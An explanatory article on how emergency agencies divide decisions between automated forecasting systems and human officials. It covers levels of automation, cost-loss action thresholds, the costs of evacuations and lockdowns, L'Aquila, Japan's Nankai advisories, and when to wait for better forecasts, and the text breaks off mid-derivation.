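# Escalating uncertain decisions from automated systems to human leaders in emergency response

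## How automated systems and officials share emergency decisions

Emergency agencies use software to forecast floods, storms, wildfires, earthquakes and epidemics, and increasingly to recommend responses. A decision-support system turns data into a forecast, a risk estimate or a recommended action for the person who must decide. Other systems, such as earthquake warning networks, send alerts themselves because no official could read the data in time. Some systems fall between these two kinds and pass only some decisions to a person, who may pass them on to someone more senior. Both steps are called escalation.

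Suppose that at 2:40 a.m. a river model forecasts a 30 per cent chance that a levee will overflow before dawn. The duty officer of a small county has about twenty minutes to decide whether to evacuate 4,000 residents, because an evacuation that starts later will not finish before the road out floods. On this forecast, an evacuation order has a 70 per cent chance of proving unnecessary. The next model run would resolve most of the uncertainty, but it takes an hour.

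### The decision chain

A public warning passes through six steps, whether software or people carry them out. The first is sensing, which draws on river gauges, seismometers, cameras, satellites and hospital reports. Second, a forecast uses this information to predict what will happen, ideally with a probability. Third, a recommendation ties the forecast to an action, such as evacuating certain streets. Fourth, authorisation comes from someone with the legal power to act or from a rule that such a person approved earlier. Fifth, the agency sends the message by phone, siren, radio or loudspeaker. Finally, the public responds.

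The duty officer works with a probability, such as 30 per cent, but residents need an instruction. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015), written for the US Army Corps of Engineers, advises against putting probabilities in public warnings because they can confuse people and lower compliance. Mileti and Sorensen argue that the message should be clear about what to do even when the flood is uncertain. The probability is therefore converted into a yes-or-no decision at the authorisation step, and much of the dispute over automation in emergencies is about who or what makes that decision.

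Each step takes time. Mileti and Sorensen divide the total into three delays:

- Warning delay runs from the first detection of the threat, or the first call to an emergency manager, to the first public warning. Forecast, recommendation and authorisation all fall inside it.
- Diffusion time runs from the first warning until people receive it.
- Protective action initiation time runs from receipt until people start to protect themselves.

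The three delays and the action itself must fit between detection and harm, as they did at the Baldwin Hills dam in Los Angeles on 14 December 1963. Seepage was discovered at 11:15 am, officials decided to evacuate at 1:45 pm, and the dam failed at 3:38 pm. Warning delay took 2 hours and 30 minutes of the 4 hours and 23 minutes available. Police, broadcasters and helicopters with loudspeakers had the remaining 1 hour and 53 minutes to warn residents, and their early warning saved lives.

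In Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, a warning issued after nearly the same delay as at Baldwin Hills came too late. *Modeling of multi-hazard warning dissemination time distributions* (Siam, Lindell and Wang, 2024) reports that the Emergency Alert System carried the warning at 5:09 am, two hours and 29 minutes after a tank car of chlorine broke open. By then the gas had already escaped, whereas the water at Baldwin Hills was still behind the dam when the order went out.

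Siam and colleagues also simulated how warnings spread, using a model that represents each resident separately. In a sudden emergency, official channels took 180 minutes to reach 92 per cent of the people at risk, while word of mouth among friends, relatives and neighbours reached 90 per cent in 13 minutes. In a slowly building emergency, official channels reached only 73 per cent in three hours, and word of mouth took more than 18 hours to reach 90 per cent. The figures depend on assumptions about when people watch television or listen to the radio and how readily they pass on a warning. Field data on both are limited, so the results are more useful for comparing channels than for planning a particular evacuation. Even so, an agency that authorises a warning ten minutes sooner but then relies on broadcasts may still face the longer delay in getting it to people.

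People who hear a warning rarely panic, but they also rarely act at once, which adds a final delay. According to Mileti and Sorensen, most first think the emergency is not happening to them, then look for confirmation and talk to others before they move. A clear message shortens this delay but never eliminates it.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the danger has come or failed to come, any decision to warn or stay silent falls into one of four boxes.

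| | The harmful event happens | The harmful event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agency warns in time | Correct warning | False alarm |
| The agency stays silent, or warns too late | Missed emergency | Correct silence |

A late warning belongs in the bottom row, because a missed emergency is a harmful event for which no warning or measure came in time. The boxes describe results, and a good decision can have a bad result. If the duty officer evacuates when the probability of harm is 30 per cent and the levee holds, that is a false alarm, but the order may still have been right. It was right if that probability was above the action threshold, the point above which acting leads to less loss, on average, than not acting.

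Dangerous events are rare, so false alarms are common even with good detectors. Suppose software checks a stream every day for ten years, during which ten dangerous floods occur. It catches nine of them and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the other 3,640 days. That is still about 36 false alarms, or four for every correct warning. An agency with such a detector has good reason to have a person check each alarm before the sirens sound.

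Correct warnings are easy to tell from false alarms in floods, since anyone can see whether the water came. This is harder in epidemics, because restrictions that stop a dangerous outbreak and restrictions against a harmless one can both result in few cases and high economic costs. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restrictions, so a correct measure can look like a false alarm.

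### How long the window stays open

The intervention window is the time during which an action can still prevent most of the harm. It closes before the harm arrives, because people need time to hear a warning and act on it. Its length varies widely between hazards, and a shorter window leaves officials less room for judgement.

Earthquake warnings leave only seconds to act. The strongest shaking spreads at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so it reaches a city 70 kilometres from the epicentre after about 20 seconds. If nearby sensors and software need eight seconds to detect the earthquake and send an alert, the city has twelve seconds left. That is enough time to get under a table or slow a train, but far too little to telephone a duty officer. Towns close to the epicentre may get no warning. Tsunamis that start near the coast raise a similar problem, and Siam and colleagues note that residents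 there must treat the shaking as their warning.

Floods, storms and wildfires usually give officials hours to decide, though a flash flood or a fast fire can leave much less and a hurricane can give days of notice. Officials may also hesitate, and delay leaves them with fewer and worse options. Mileti and Sorensen note that people with plenty of time can drive away, while those with little must often leave on foot. Once a dam is breaching, the measures they list include grabbing hold of something sturdy or something that floats.

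In an epidemic, officials have days or weeks to decide. Ministers can consult scientists, lawyers and one another, and no one has to decide alone at night. But officials can't see when time is running out, because case counts lag behind infections. People must first fall ill and take a test, and a laboratory must report the result. If infections double every four days, delaying a measure by eight days means four times as many people are infected when it begins.

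### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. It separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, a flood service may fully automate its gauges and forecasts but leave the choice of action to an official.

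They use a ten-level scale for that choice. The table groups the levels and adds, in the last column, what each implies for an official who is asleep or on another call.

| Level | What the computer does | If the official does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 to 4 | Lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
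| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or when its own rules call for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

In emergencies, the distinction between levels 5 and 6 matters most. At level 5, the system acts only after an official approves, while at level 6 it acts after a set time unless an official vetoes the action. At level 7 and above, the decision is fully automated, because people learn of it only afterwards, if at all.

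Approval and a veto window can use the same forecast, screen and official, and they give the same result as long as the official answers promptly. When nobody answers, a system that needs approval does not act and can miss a real flood, while a system with a veto window acts anyway and can raise a false alarm. An agency choosing between them should decide which of these errors it would rather risk, and should know how often messages go unanswered.

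The time available also limits the choice of automation level. With twenty minutes, the county could give its duty officer ten to object and still have ten left. An earthquake network cannot spare ten seconds for this, so it must either issue warnings fully automatically or give none. Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of high automation where decisions are risky and the situation uncertain, but accepted it where a person has no time to respond, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down.

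They also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply taking it over. A hydrologist who once read the gauges now judges alarms, which takes a different skill and gives less practice at reading gauges. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviews 198 studies and lists limited testing of decision-making algorithms and opaque coordination between people and automation among the field's persistent problems. Its scheme has four layers: monitoring, decision-making, response, and learning from feedback. The 2000 model has no counterpart to the learning layer, and most places have few real disasters to learn from.

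### What agencies use, and what they promise

The most detailed recent account of practice in the United States comes from the AI for Disasters + Emergencies initiative, a coalition that the Markle Foundation set up. Its partner Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, spoke with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Drawing on these talks, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) conclude in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that sophisticated AI is not yet widespread in emergency management. The sample is small and drawn from people willing to attend a workshop on the subject, so it shows the kinds of use well but is a poor guide to how common each is.

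Chatbots built on large language models came up most often. Staff use them for research, notes, translation, exercise scenarios and the action plans that guide a response. One state official had used them to cut the time needed to prepare requests for a federal disaster declaration from several days to hours. Some agencies have approved a particular model. Elsewhere, staff use personal accounts and said they enter only public information. Managers worried that less experienced colleagues would miss an error in a chatbot's output and base a recommendation on it. A chatbot can influence a decision even if nobody designed it for that purpose. For example, a wrong summary can reach the person who authorises an evacuation as part of a recommendation, without any rule about who checks it.

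The organisations that have tools to watch for danger are mostly larger ones: state agencies, national charities, and populous cities and counties. Greenberg and Anderson mention computer vision, incident detection platforms and dashboards that follow social media. Liu and colleagues describe monitoring that combines thermal imaging, drones and AI to find forest fires early. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier*, Honolulu's city council gave the city's emergency department $300,000 towards a system that will use machine learning to analyse camera and gauge data and flag emerging floods. The department plans to run a pilot first and may later use the system for wildfires and tsunamis.

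The US Energy Department has gone further in automating its monitoring. Since January 2025 it has used a commercial AI tool to report incidents around its sites, including those of the agency that maintains nuclear weapons. FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI* (2026) quotes the department as saying the tool stands "in place of a large team". That team would have done coding and development, so the quote does not show that the tool replaced staff who respond to incidents. The department's public inventory does not include how it limits the tool's risks, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

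Officials want such tools to help with situational awareness, meaning a current and accurate picture of what is going on. Those in the Aspen Digital workshops named this as their hardest task and feared that misreading a key sign among too many feeds would lead them to act wrongly or fail to act. In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, a study for the Department of Homeland Security, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) found the same gap and proposed AI agents to merge the feeds into one shared picture. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* counted 1,179 AI-enabled products that might serve emergency managers. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), the overview that accompanies the RAND and Aspen Digital studies, notes that many of these products target general commercial uses and that coverage is greatest in response, such as hazard monitoring,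 public alerts and evacuation support.

Agencies almost unanimously say that humans should stay involved in decisions. Honolulu's emergency director, Randal Collins, told the council that an official would review and verify every conclusion of the flood system: "There will always, always be a human element to this". Greenberg and Anderson make "human-in-the-loop" one of their guiding principles, meaning that AI supports human judgement and public officials stay accountable for decisions based on AI.

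Such promises can leave unclear how much a system may do on its own. Collins's version amounts to requiring human approval, which suits a flood that takes hours to build but would make an earthquake alert too slow. Officials can remain accountable at every level on the scale, since a mayor can answer for a siren that went off automatically. One city in the workshops is building dispatch software to automate "human-approved notifications". That could mean that a person approves each message during the emergency, or that a person approved the wording and the conditions for sending it months before, in which case no human judges the emergency itself.

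How well escalation works at night depends on staffing. Greenberg and Anderson report that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and that nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. The only official available to make an escalated decision overnight may be one person on call at home.

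## Weighing a false alarm against a missed emergency

The duty officer who sees a 30 per cent flood forecast at 2:40 a.m. could order an unnecessary evacuation or fail to evacuate before a flood, and the second mistake is much more expensive. Suppose that evacuating the 4,000 residents costs $4 million and would prevent $60 million of harm, mostly deaths and injuries, if the levee overflows. Failing to evacuate before a flood would then cost 15 times as much as a false alarm. The officer should therefore evacuate at a probability well below 50 per cent, and the two figures determine how far below.

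### Deriving the action threshold

Weather forecasters have a formula for this, the cost-loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model of the same name, credits the rule to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977 and uses it to measure how useful the model's forecasts are. Let C be the cost of protecting people, L the loss that protection avoids and p the probability of the harmful event. An officer who evacuates pays C whether or not the flood comes. An officer who does nothing loses L with probability p, which comes to pL on average over many such nights. Evacuating is cheaper on average when C < pL, or in other words when

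p > C / L

The action threshold is the ratio C/L, which for the county is 4/60, or about 6.7 per cent. At a 30 per cent forecast, leaving everyone at home costs 0.3 × $60 million = $18 million on average, so the officer should order the evacuation.

With a threshold this low, most justified evacuations will prove unnecessary. Suppose the county faces 100 nights with a forecast 10 per cent chance of levee failure. Evacuating every time costs $400 million, and the levee holds on 90 of the nights. Never evacuating costs $600 million, because ten floods each do $60 million of harm. The county saves $200 million by accepting 90 false alarms, although critics looking only at its false-alarm rate would think it incompetent.

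The cost-loss rule assumes that an evacuation costs the same whether or not the flood comes. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, drop that assumption and give each of the four possible outcomes its own cost: cTP for a correct warning, cFP for a false alarm, cFN for a missed emergency and cTN for correct silence. Acting then costs p·cTP + (1 − p)·cFP on average, and not acting costs p·cFN + (1 − p)·cTN. Acting is at least as cheap when

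p(cFN − cTP) ≥ (1 − p)(cFP − cTN)

and solving for p gives the general threshold:

p ≥ (cFP − cTN) / ((cFP + cFN) − (cTP + cTN))

The threshold is the false alarm's share of the combined loss from the two errors. The numerator is the extra loss from acting when nothing happens, and the denominator adds the extra loss from failing to act when an emergency occurs.

When cFP and cTP both equal C, cFN equals L and cTN is zero, the formula reduces to C / ((C + L) − C), which is the simple rule, C/L. The table shows how the county's threshold changes when one of these assumptions changes. Costs are in millions of dollars, and cTN is zero in every row.

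| Situation | False alarm | Correct warning | Missed emergency | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 4 | 60 | 6.7% |
| The flood also ruins $100 million of buildings that nobody can move | 4 | 104 | 160 | 6.7% |
| The evacuation itself causes $1 million of injuries | 5 | 5 | 60 | 8.3% |
| A false alarm costs a further $2 million in lost trust | 6 | 4 | 60 | 9.7% |
| The order comes late and prevents only half the harm | 4 | 34 | 60 | 13.3% |

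Only the harm that evacuating can prevent counts, which excludes the ruined buildings because the county loses them whatever the officer does. A late order prevents less harm, so the case for evacuating weakens as the intervention window closes.

Parag and colleagues point out that some threshold applies even when nobody knows the costs accurately. The threshold rises towards 100 per cent as false alarms become vastly more expensive than missed emergencies, and falls towards zero in the opposite case. Officials who have never calculated a threshold still act on one. For example, an official who refuses to evacuate the county when the probability is below 50 per cent is acting as if the evacuation cost $30 million. The formula also covers lifting epidemic restrictions, where the action is to relax them and the false alarm is relaxing them too soon.

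### Forecasts that can support a low threshold

A threshold is only useful if the forecast probabilities are right. *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module for transformer frost nowcasting without leaf-sensor inputs* (2026), a paper on frost warnings for growers, states that acting at C/L is optimal if the probability is well calibrated. If floods follow only 3 per cent of the forecasts that give a 10 per cent chance, a county with a 10 per cent threshold will evacuate when the real risk is 3 per cent. The paper corrects such errors by fitting a non-decreasing curve to past forecasts and outcomes, which converts each forecast probability into the frequency that was observed. Frost is common enough to supply the data for this, but levee failures are too rare, so a flood agency may have no way to check whether its probabilities are accurate.

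Forecasters can also express a warning system's worth in money. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on predicting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, assigns a cost C to every warning, correct or false, and a loss L to every missed event. The stream detector caught nine of ten floods in ten years and raised about 36 false alarms. At the county's prices, its 45 evacuations and one missed flood cost $240 million. Never evacuating would have cost $600 million, and a perfect forecast $40 million. The detector therefore saved $360 million of a possible $560 million, a relative economic value of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than a fixed policy such as never evacuating. It would still have saved money with 125 false alarms.

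A detector that gives only yes or no has a built-in threshold, which may be wrong for the person using it. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared a single yes-or-no forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together yield a probability. For unusual warmth one day ahead, the yes-or-no forecast had value only for users with a cost-loss ratio between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. The county, at 0.067, would barely benefit from the yes-or-no forecast, and users with more at stake, whose ratios fall below 0.06, would do as well without it.

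Even ensembles stop being useful when the stakes are high enough. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that AI models struggled to provide value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios below 0.01, where a miss costs over 100 times as much as a precaution. Many emergency decisions fall in this range.

### What an evacuation costs

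The county's $4 million is a plausible figure for a small evacuation. WBHM's *1 reason people don't evacuate for hurricanes?* cites Pallab Mozumder, an economist at Florida International University, who estimates that evacuating cost a household $1,500 to $3,000 in recent hurricanes. Two decades earlier, it typically cost $350 to $550 in today's money. If the 4,000 residents live in 1,600 households, leaving home costs them between $2.4 million and $4.8 million, not counting closed shops or police overtime. Evacuating a hospital can cost more than all of this. For one in Savannah, Georgia, the estimated cost is $9.5 million in expenses and lost revenue, which the hospital would bear even before the winds arrived.

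Emergency managers long estimated the cost of larger evacuations at one million dollars per mile of coastline. In *One Million Dollars per Mile?*, a 2003 paper that Appalachian State University put online much later, Whitehead (2025) noted that no other estimate existed and used a survey of North Carolina residents to build a better one. Whitehead's costs vary with the strength of the storm, how people behave and how many live there, which a flat rate per mile leaves out. Later estimates of the total cost range from $11 million to more than $120 million per hurricane, so an official who borrows a figure from another storm could set a threshold many times too high or too low.

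All of these figures cover only the period until soon after people go home. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, compared evacuated US counties with similarly affected counties that had no order, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the order from that of the storm. The evacuated counties had fewer deaths, but also lower incomes, less employment and fewer businesses into the second year, probably because residents of wealthier neighbourhoods came back late. Kaplan weighed lives saved against these lasting losses for orders issued from 2016 to 2022. The largest orders were worth far more than they cost, but the typical order was not. Whether C should include such losses is one of the more consequential disputes about evacuation costs, since leaving them out makes most orders look better.

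The loss side of the ratio is harder still, because it requires a price for a life. Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, worked through an example for Mount Vesuvius, near Naples. They write the threshold as

C / L = (R / V) / E

where R is the economic loss per evacuee, V the amount the authorities would pay to save a life, and E the share of evacuees who would owe their lives to the order. For a three-month evacuation they put R at €8,000. For V they used a scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away for good. With 3.5 people to a family, that is about €8,600 each, and a long-term resident's chance of dying in an eruption was about 1 in 100. The state was thus paying roughly €860,000 per life saved, and Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to a minimum of €800,000. They took E as 10 per cent, since simulations suggested that one flow of hot gas and ash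 would hit 10 to 20 per cent of the area. The result is a threshold of 10 per cent.

That number is sensitive to its inputs. If E is 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. If the state valued a life at €8 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. The price of a life also comes from an offer to relocate, whose size depends on the government's budget as well as on what it thinks lives are worth. The calculation is still useful, because anyone who thinks 10 per cent is too high or too low can see which figure to dispute.

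A single total in money doesn't show who bears the losses. Marzocchi and Woo note that visitors lose little in a false alarm, since their homes and jobs are elsewhere, while residents may lose their livelihoods for months. They also suggest that giving evacuees food or a living allowance lowers the cost of evacuation and hence the threshold. This is true only for the evacuees. The state pays for the aid, so the total cost to society stays about the same, although more people may be able to leave. Woo (2008) had already stressed in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* that the casualties from a late call can far outweigh the monetary cost of a mass evacuation.

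### Weighing disease against restrictions

Epidemic restrictions are harder to price than evacuations. Researchers have modelled how national output falls with the strictness and length of a lockdown, but people also choose to stay at home when infections rise, so some of the loss would have happened without a lockdown. Other harms, such as damage to mental health and the effects of cancelled operations, appear late. *When should lockdown be implemented?* (Doyle, Cumming and colleagues, 2024) avoids pricing these harms by examining how the best policy changes as a government gives more weight to the harm from disease or from restrictions.

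Doyle and colleagues simulated a new pathogen in a population of about one million, where each infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions. The government could do nothing, order a partial lockdown that cut transmission by 40 per cent, or order a full lockdown that cut it by 70 per cent. The researchers compared four strategies that differed only in the hospital occupancy at which the government switched between these options.

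| Strategy | Partial lockdown starts | Full lockdown starts | Full eases to partial | All measures end | Course without a vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 | 500 | 150 | 50 | High first peak, one full lockdown |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 | Least disease, constant switching between partial and full |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 | Two full lockdowns in quick succession, then smaller waves |
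| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 | Four full lockdowns, most time without measures |

New measures take effect after three days. Each state lasts at least three weeks before the government may relax it and two weeks before it may tighten it, and the government never relaxes while occupancy is rising. The total cost of a strategy is

J = Σ [ w·H / 30,100 + (1 − w)·u² / 252.5 ] + exp(2 × (peak occupancy − capacity))

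The sum runs over every day. H is the day's hospital admissions and u is the cut in transmission. The penalty for restrictions depends on u², which is 0.16 in a partial lockdown and 0.49 in a full one, so a full lockdown is penalized about three times as heavily. The two large constants bring the hospital and restriction terms to a similar scale. The weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the government cares about disease relative to restrictions. The last term is close to zero until hospitals overflow and then rises steeply. One patient above capacity adds more than 7 to a total whose other parts cannot exceed 1, which in practice rules out any strategy that overfills the hospitals.

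A minister could not easily say what a weight of 0.5 means, but the formula converts it into a trade-off that a cabinet could debate. At 0.5, one day of full lockdown counts as much as 58 hospital admissions. At 0.8 it counts as much as 15, and at 0.2 as much as 234.

Over one year, either Slow control or Suppression was best, depending on the weight. Over longer periods, any of the four strategies could be best, depending on the weight and on hospital capacity. When Doyle and colleagues lowered capacity from 1,250 to 1,000 patients, Cautious easing and Slow control were no longer viable, because their first wave peaked at 1,052 patients.

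The prospect of a vaccine changed the ranking again. Suppression was most likely to be best when the government cared mainly about disease and expected an effective vaccine soon, since strict measures then only had to last until it arrived. If the vaccine came late, Suppression meant very long restrictions and little reduction in hospital admissions compared with the other strategies. When the government gave less weight to disease, Slow control or Rapid control did better, and which of the two was better depended on when the vaccine came and how many people it protected.

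To account for this uncertainty, Doyle and colleagues tried four sets of beliefs, in which the vaccine takes an average of 420 or 720 days to arrive and protects an average of 25 or 75 per cent of people. They then ranked the strategies in several ways, including by average cost and by near-worst cost, which only 5 per cent of outcomes exceed. With an early and effective vaccine expected, and a middling weight, Suppression had the lowest average cost but did less well on near-worst cost. In this model, a government that fears the worst has a reason to avoid the strictest strategy, because the worst case includes a vaccine that does not arrive in time.

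The simulation considers only four of a huge number of possible strategies, assumes compliance stays constant however many lockdowns there have been, and includes no penalty for changing course. Varying the disease's characteristics changed the epidemics but left the ranking of the strategies largely intact.

A separate model, in *Optimal social distancing in epidemic control* (Pisaneschi, Tarani and colleagues, 2024), suggests how sensitive such answers can be to the weight placed on economic and social costs. The researchers modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy, with 70 per cent of people complying, and raised that weight in steps from 0 to 1. The best policy was to eliminate the virus below about 0.37, to suppress it between 0.37 and 0.46, and to let it spread slowly without swamping the hospitals only between 0.46 and 0.49. Above 0.49 hospitals overflowed, and above 0.80 the best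 policy was to do nothing. Few politicians could defend choosing a weight of 0.45 over one of 0.48, although the first leads to suppression and the second to slow spread.

### Who sets the threshold

If the threshold depends on the value placed on a life and the weight given to restrictions, it matters who chooses them. The earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 6 April 2009 shaped thinking on this question. Small tremors had shaken the town since January, and a local technician had alarmed residents with unofficial predictions. On 31 March the civil protection department convened its scientific advisers there. They correctly concluded that a run of small earthquakes does not reliably predict a strong one. The department's vice-director, who was not a seismologist, wrongly told a press conference that "the scientific community tells us there is no danger". A court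 convicted six scientists and the vice-director of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

*Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) argues that the authorities let themselves be drawn into a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake would come. The tremors had raised the probability perhaps 100-fold, but it was still so low that raising an alarm was over 100 times more likely to prove wrong than staying silent. The probability was far below the threshold for a measure like the county's, which was 6.7 per cent. Sleeping outdoors, a customary precaution in the region, means one uncomfortable night for a family and so has a much lower threshold. One father remembered the official reassurances and persuaded his family to stay in their flat, where his wife and daughter died. If officials had given a probability instead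 of saying there was "no danger", the mayor and the family could have reached different decisions.

Jordan also chaired the commission that the Italian government set up after the disaster. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) distinguishes a forecast, which gives a probability, from a prediction, which asserts that an earthquake will or will not happen. It recommends that scientists supply forecasts and that the authorities agree in advance on probability thresholds for different measures, supported by cost-benefit analysis. Short-term probabilities of a large earthquake usually stay below 1 per cent a day, so any rule that turns them into alarms will produce many false alarms, many misses or both. Jordan argues that scientific advisers should describe the hazard, and civil authorities should weigh protective action against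 the consequences of false alarms and missed events. *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2014) adds that forecasters must also give the probability of strong shaking at a given place, which a mayor needs to know.

Volcanic evacuations show why it matters to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to act on it. According to Marzocchi and Woo, a scientist may consider a 5 per cent chance of a deadly flow too low to justify calling an evacuation, for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. A resident may find the same risk intolerable. When officials ask a scientist whether to evacuate, the answer depends on the scientist's own threshold for acting, which reflects professional reputation as well as the lives at risk.

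Japan has since tried something close to the commission's arrangement. On 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory for the Nankai Trough, an 800-kilometre undersea zone off the Pacific coast. The advisory meant that the risk had risen but was still low. A week later the minister for disaster management lifted the government's call for special precautions (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution Regarding "Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory"*, 2024). Towns and cities chose their own measures. The Associated Press reported in *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion* (2024) that the seaside town of Shirahama closed its outdoor hot springs and parks for a week and cancelled its fireworks, while Higashi Osaka only asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel.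 The Korea Times (2024) reported that at least 9,400 people cancelled hotel bookings in western Kochi, at a cost of about 140 million yen ($948,000).

No megaquake followed that week, and the hotels lost money. But the Japanese government projects more than 200,000 tsunami deaths in the worst Nankai scenario, and *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes* estimates that early evacuation and clear warnings would cut that to about 90,000. When a later advisory covered Hokkaido and the Sanriku coast, officials put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at 1 per cent. Avaz's *Japan upozorio na megazemljotres* reported that they told people to keep working but to carry an emergency bag with supplies, shoes and a helmet. These precautions require so little that a 1 per cent probability justifies them, even if they save only a few lives.

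### Values inside the forecast

Oreskes (2015), in *How Earth Science Has Become a Social Science*, disputes the assumption behind the division of labour, that the forecast itself is free of value choices. Climate prediction, hydrology and earthquake risk assessment now include assumptions about how people and institutions behave and about social and monetary costs, often added by scientists with little or no training in these subjects.

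The objection is strongest for forecasts of harm. The 10 per cent in the Vesuvius calculation looks like a purely physical estimate, but whether an evacuation saves someone also depends on how quickly people leave. Even to forecast only the earthquake, someone must choose the magnitude, the area and the number of days to cover. Counting only earthquakes above magnitude 6 implies that damage from smaller ones does not matter.

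When forecasts are imperfect, choosing a forecasting method also involves a value judgment, though a less visible one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compared ways of combining several probabilities into one, using the costs of sending a case for review rather than those of an evacuation. The true probability gives the lowest avoidable expense at every cost-loss ratio, so scientists who knew it could report it without knowing how anyone would use it. Real forecasters have only approximations, and the best one can depend on the cost-loss ratio. In one of the paper's test settings, four combination formulas led to the same expense at a ratio of 0.5. At 0.2, simple averaging led to an expense of 0.182, while the lowest attainable was 0.165. A forecaster who picks a method because it performs well at 0.5 is therefore making a choice that affects a county with a ratio of 0.067.

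So the principle holds as a rule about responsibility, although it does not describe how forecasts are made. Officials should decide how much weight to give a life, because voters can remove them. Forecasters should give them a probability, along with the definitions and assumptions behind it. This is even more urgent for decision-support systems, because software that recommends "evacuate" has already applied a threshold. An agency that has not seen how the threshold balances false alarms against missed emergencies has left that decision to a supplier.

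### Deciding without a trusted probability

Sometimes no one can produce a trustworthy probability, perhaps because a levee has no record of failure or a virus is new. *Shallow Versus Deep Uncertainties in Natural Hazard Assessments* (2013) borrows a distinction from risk analysis that covers such cases. Uncertainty is shallow when the outcome is unknown but the odds are roughly known, as with dice, and deep when the odds themselves are in doubt.

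The most cautious response is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For the county, evacuating costs at most $4 million and staying could cost $60 million, so under this rule it would evacuate. Because the rule ignores how likely a flood is, and a flood is always possible, the county would have to evacuate every night of the year.

Minimax regret is less extreme. The regret of an action is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best action, judged once the outcome is known. A false alarm brings $4 million of regret. A missed flood brings $56 million, since evacuating would still have cost $4 million. The rule selects the action with the smallest maximum regret, which here is again to evacuate. With only these two options, it favours acting whenever C is less than half of L, as if the flood had a 50 per cent chance. It is therefore also a poor rule for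 an ordinary night.

Both rules are more useful when several models give different but plausible probabilities. Suppose three flood models give probabilities of 2, 10 and 25 per cent, and nobody knows which to believe. The county also has a third option, to evacuate only the lowest streets, which costs $1 million and prevents $40 million of the harm. The table gives the average cost of each option under each model in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

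| Option | 2% model | 10% model | 25% model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 1.2 (0) | 6 (3) | 15 (11) | 11 |
| Lowest streets leave | 1.4 (0.2) | 3 (0) | 6 (2) | 2 |
| Everyone leaves | 4 (2.8) | 4 (1) | 4 (0) | 2.8 |

Minimax regret leads to the partial evacuation, which never costs over $2 million more than the best option. The worst-case rule leads to the full evacuation, which never costs more than $4 million. Either choice is defensible. The partial evacuation is also robust, meaning it does reasonably well whichever model is right. A robust option is often a smaller step that officials can extend later.

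These rules also have a weakness, because their results depend on which models are in the table. If a fourth model is added that gives a 60 per cent chance of flooding, the regret of the partial evacuation rises to $9 million, and the rule then favours full evacuation. That one pessimistic model has as much influence as the other three together, however doubtful it is. An agency that relies on minimax regret should therefore settle its list of models before the emergency, so that nobody can add or drop a model at 2:40 a.m. to get the answer they want.

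## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

The cost-loss rule treats an evacuation as a single choice between acting and not acting. At 2:40 a.m. the duty officer can also wait an hour for the next model run. The new forecast may show that the levee will hold, which would spare the county a $4 million evacuation. But waiting uses up part of the intervention window, and a later order protects fewer people.

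### What an hour of waiting is worth

Suppose the next model run will settle whether a flood is coming. There is a 70 per cent chance that it will rule out a flood, so waiting saves 0.7 × $4 million = $2.8 million on average. Let d be the share of the preventable harm that can no longer be prevented after an hour's delay. The probability of a flood is 0.3, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × d × $60 million, or $18 million × d. Waiting is better if d is below about 16 per cent. Because the county's road out floods soon, d might be 50 per cent. The expected loss would then be $9 million, and the officer should order the evacuation at once.

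With the symbols from the cost-loss rule, waiting is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·C > p·d·L

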